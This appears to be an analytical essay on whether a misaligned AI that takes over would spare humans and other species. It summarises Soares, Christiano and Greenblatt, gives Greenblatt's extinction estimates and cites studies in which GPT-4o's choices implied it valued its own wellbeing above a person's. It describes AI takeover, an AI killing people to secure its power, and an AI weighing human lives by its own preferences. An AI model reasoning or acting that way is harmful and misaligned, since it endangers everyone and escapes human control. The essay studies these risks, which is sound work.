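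An AI could also care about people in many different ways. Suppose it gives a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, in which case humanity would last only until somebody wished for its destruction. It might hold people permanently to the moral views of the 2020s. Or it might count all animals as people and create ideal conditions for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth, with about 55 billion in the soil for every human.

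Christiano thought this made kindness sound much stranger than it is. He argued that if you try to help some creatures and they hate your plan, you would ordinarily try another, and that an AI that respected people's wishes even slightly would notice that they didn't want it to kill or rewrite them. Soares replied that people might agree to a series of small changes, one at a time, and end up as something they would have refused to become. By the end of the exchange in *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them.

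This leaves Soares and Greenblatt with a smaller disagreement than they started with. Soares's examples are good reasons to expect a bad life under such an AI, but several involve no deaths. They support a prediction of extinction only if the AI changes people so much that no humans remain. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if the AI changes them that much without their consent, so his figures already include some of what Soares predicts.

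### How models have answered so far

Current models have some preferences about human and animal lives, at least when researchers ask. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then found the scores for these outcomes that best explained the choices, and used them to calculate exchange rates between lives. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it valued a life in the United States less than one in China, and a life in China less than one in Pakistan. Its choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

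Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' attitudes to animals in *Speciesism in AI*, partly with 1,003 statements that treated animals as less important because of their species. The models recognised these statements reliably but seldom condemned them. They chose to save one human over several animals more often than human participants did. But they showed no preference between species when the two individuals had equal mental abilities, and they tended to favour an animal over a human with lower mental abilities.

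These results are weak evidence for Christiano's expectation that training on human writing leaves some regard for living things, and for Soares's expectation that this regard takes forms nobody chose. The models gave up nothing by answering, and a model that has to choose between two lives cannot reply that they are equal, so a small quirk can look like a real difference in how much it values them. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies. If a later AI did rank minds by ability, though, it might not rank humans very high.

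### Payment from somebody else

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody made it worthwhile. In the simplest case, which Soares concedes, the AI stores human minds and sells them to aliens it meets later. It would not know whether such buyers existed, but storing people's brains as data would take almost no resources. The reader who doubted that an AI would care even slightly about people put the combined chance of such a sale, or of a deal with aliens the AI never meets, at 5 to 10%. He thought the aliens would need an unusual sort of kindness, because they would have to mind the loss of humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy creatures instead.

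An AI might also spare people because it suspected it was being tested. Turchin describes a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson, in which people promise that if they ever build a friendly AI, they will have it simulate unfriendly ones and shut down any that kill their simulated humans. An unfriendly AI in the real world could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it put the chance at one in a million, and would lose everything by killing people in a simulation, then sparing them would be worth a millionth of its resources, or 60,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

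This argument has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of heaven makes it sensible to believe in God. The simulators might instead reward AIs that kill people. Turchin replies that the two cases are not symmetrical, since an AI that spares people can change its mind later. He admits that an AI could protect itself from such arguments by ignoring all tiny chances of huge rewards.

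One proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without any contact because each can predict what the other would do. Suppose humanity builds its AI well in one world and badly in another, perhaps in a distant region of the same enormous universe, and the badly built AI wants paperclips. People in the first world control many galaxies and want the people in the second to live. They can't send anything there, but they can make some paperclips at home if they predict that an AI like the second world's would spare its humans. If that AI values paperclips wherever they are, and can work out that people elsewhere reason this way, it gets more paperclips by sparing humans.

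A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many agents that think alike, an AI's choice is evidence about what the others choose. An AI that looks after the weak creatures in its power can then expect similar agents elsewhere to look after things it values, without any specific bargain between them.

Soares has argued that none of this will give us a good future. The AIs in question cooperate only when their own choice to do so gets them more paperclips. Someone therefore has to offer them something in return, and the natural candidates are humans in worlds where things went well. There may be very few of those, and they would have to deal with a great many failed worlds, each with an AI with different goals. They also wouldn't gain by swapping half of their own universe for half of someone else's, since they could simply keep their own half. Aliens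 could sell insurance against this sort of disaster, but they would prefer customers who can predict them and keep a bargain, and humans currently can do neither. If aliens rescued us anyway, Soares says, it would be because of their compassion and not our skill at decision theory.

Soares's argument is very strong against the hope of getting half the universe, but weaker against the hope of staying alive, which takes so few resources. If only one world in a million succeeds, each success has to cover about a million failures. At one part in 60 billion of the successful world's resources for each failure, the total is about a 60,000th of what that world owns. If one in ten billion succeeds, the total is a sixth, and those asked to give it up might well refuse. These figures assume that a galaxy's worth of payment buys a galaxy's worth of delay, which is generous for a trade between parties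 that can never meet. Soares himself claims only that we would lose nearly everything we could have reached, not that we would get nothing.

### When a low price saves nobody

A patient AI would lose only one part in 60 billion by sparing people. But if an AI discounted the future at 5% a year, as many human investors do, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4%. That is 250 million times the share of galaxies it would lose through the delay. Greenblatt counts impatience as one of the main reasons an AI that cared slightly about people could still fail to save them. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a long and risky takeover, and more reason to accept a deal with humans beforehand.

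A race between AIs has the same effect. In the earlier example, where AIs double their robots every thirty days, one that stopped for a month to build shelters would end up half the size of a rival that didn't. If they all stopped together, none would fall behind and they would again give up almost nothing by sparing people, but they would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Even AIs with little wish to grow might be unable to protect people if another AI wanted to grow and they could neither persuade nor defeat it.

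An AI could also never get round to sparing life. For someone with savings of $100,000, one part in 60 billion is less than two ten-thousandths of a cent. People don't keep track of good deeds that small, because remembering one would take more effort than doing it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never act on their extremely small priorities, but he thinks an AI planning a whole planet's industry might be better at it. He calls this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

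Caring slightly about people would not stop an AI that had a large reason to kill them. If killing most people would raise its chance of holding on to power from 98% to 99%, that increase would be worth 1% of everything to it, which is 600 million times what it would lose from the month's delay. Only an AI that cared a great deal about people would turn that down.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

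Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt tried to break the question down in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to every human's death within 300 years. He does not count people who agree to become uploads as dead.

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from payment by others.
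2. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, because of impatience, a race or neglect. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and works.
3. He thinks there is a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This lowers the chance of failure in the previous step from 20% to about 15%. The AI might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.
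4. He concludes that industrial growth has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. On average it kills about 30% of humanity.
5. An AI might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that is as bad as death, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
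6. The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction, kills 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24% (15 + 4 + 5), which he rounds to 25%. If the causes are independent, the total is nearer 22%, because simple addition counts some worlds more than once. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 26 points to the expected share of people killed, bringing it to roughly half of humanity.

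The 15% chance of extinction from industry matches the 15% chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, which fits Greenblatt's view that an AI with no such motive would let everybody die. If the two figures are linked this way, readers can change one input at a time and see how the result changes.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
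| Hostile motives twice as likely | 26% | 53% |
| Takeover twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| Chance of any motive to spare people falls to 50% | 54% | 70% |
| The same chance falls to 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

The chance that the AI has some motive to spare people matters far more than anything else. Greenblatt has said elsewhere that he gives roughly even odds to the AI being slightly kind, and that he thinks it somewhat more likely that aliens or other worlds would reward it for sparing people. The 50% row applies to someone who accepts his odds of kindness but doesn't believe in such a reward, and in that row extinction is more likely than not.

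The doubtful reader of the Redwood Research notes gave a range of at most 10 to 15%, and the last row uses the middle of it. He allowed 1% for preferences from training, 1% for deals with humans in other worlds, and the rest for aliens. He and Greenblatt accept much the same outline of the argument, but their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of four. Nobody has a good way to measure the input they disagree on. The studies of present models come closest, but they do not cover aliens.

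### Which other species each motive would save

Greenblatt's figures cover only humans. His least demanding ways of sparing people would do little for other species, since uploaded people need no food and people in shelters need only their crops, the microbes inside them and perhaps a few pets. An AI that cared just enough to accept a month's delay might save every human and still boil the oceans.

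An AI would seldom leave other species out because of the resources needed to save them, though. If it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources, it could accept a five-year delay, which is longer than Greenblatt thinks it would take to keep the whole Earth livable. It could also bring animals into the shelters. All the wild mammals on land weigh about a twentieth as much as all humans, so if they needed as much habitat for their weight as Turchin allows for people, they would add only 5% to the total. Tigers would need more room than that, but even a hundred times more would take a small share of the resources of an AI that was on its way to other galaxies, so whether it made room for them would depend on what it cared about.

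One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that AIs might learn to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally. Such AIs would not create humans if there were none, but they would avoid harming those that already existed. The same respect could extend to elephants and octopuses. Christiano's kind of care would protect creatures that want things, so it would be more likely to save a cow than a moss, although keeping the cow alive would also require keeping some grass. An AI whose main goal was to reduce suffering might decide that most wild animals would be better off not being born.

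An AI that spared life as part of a trade would spare only what the other side wanted. Humans in a luckier world might want to save forests and whales as well as people, and even if saving the whole Earth took a few galaxies, that would be a small share of their resources. Aliens might be more interested in whatever was rarest, which could be human civilisation or the octopus. If they would accept records instead of living things, the AI would have no reason to keep anything alive.

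An AI that killed people out of hatred, or to secure its power, would not have the same reason to kill other species. But they would still be living on land that it might want, and an AI that had killed all humans to make its power 1% safer would probably not accept much delay to spare other species.
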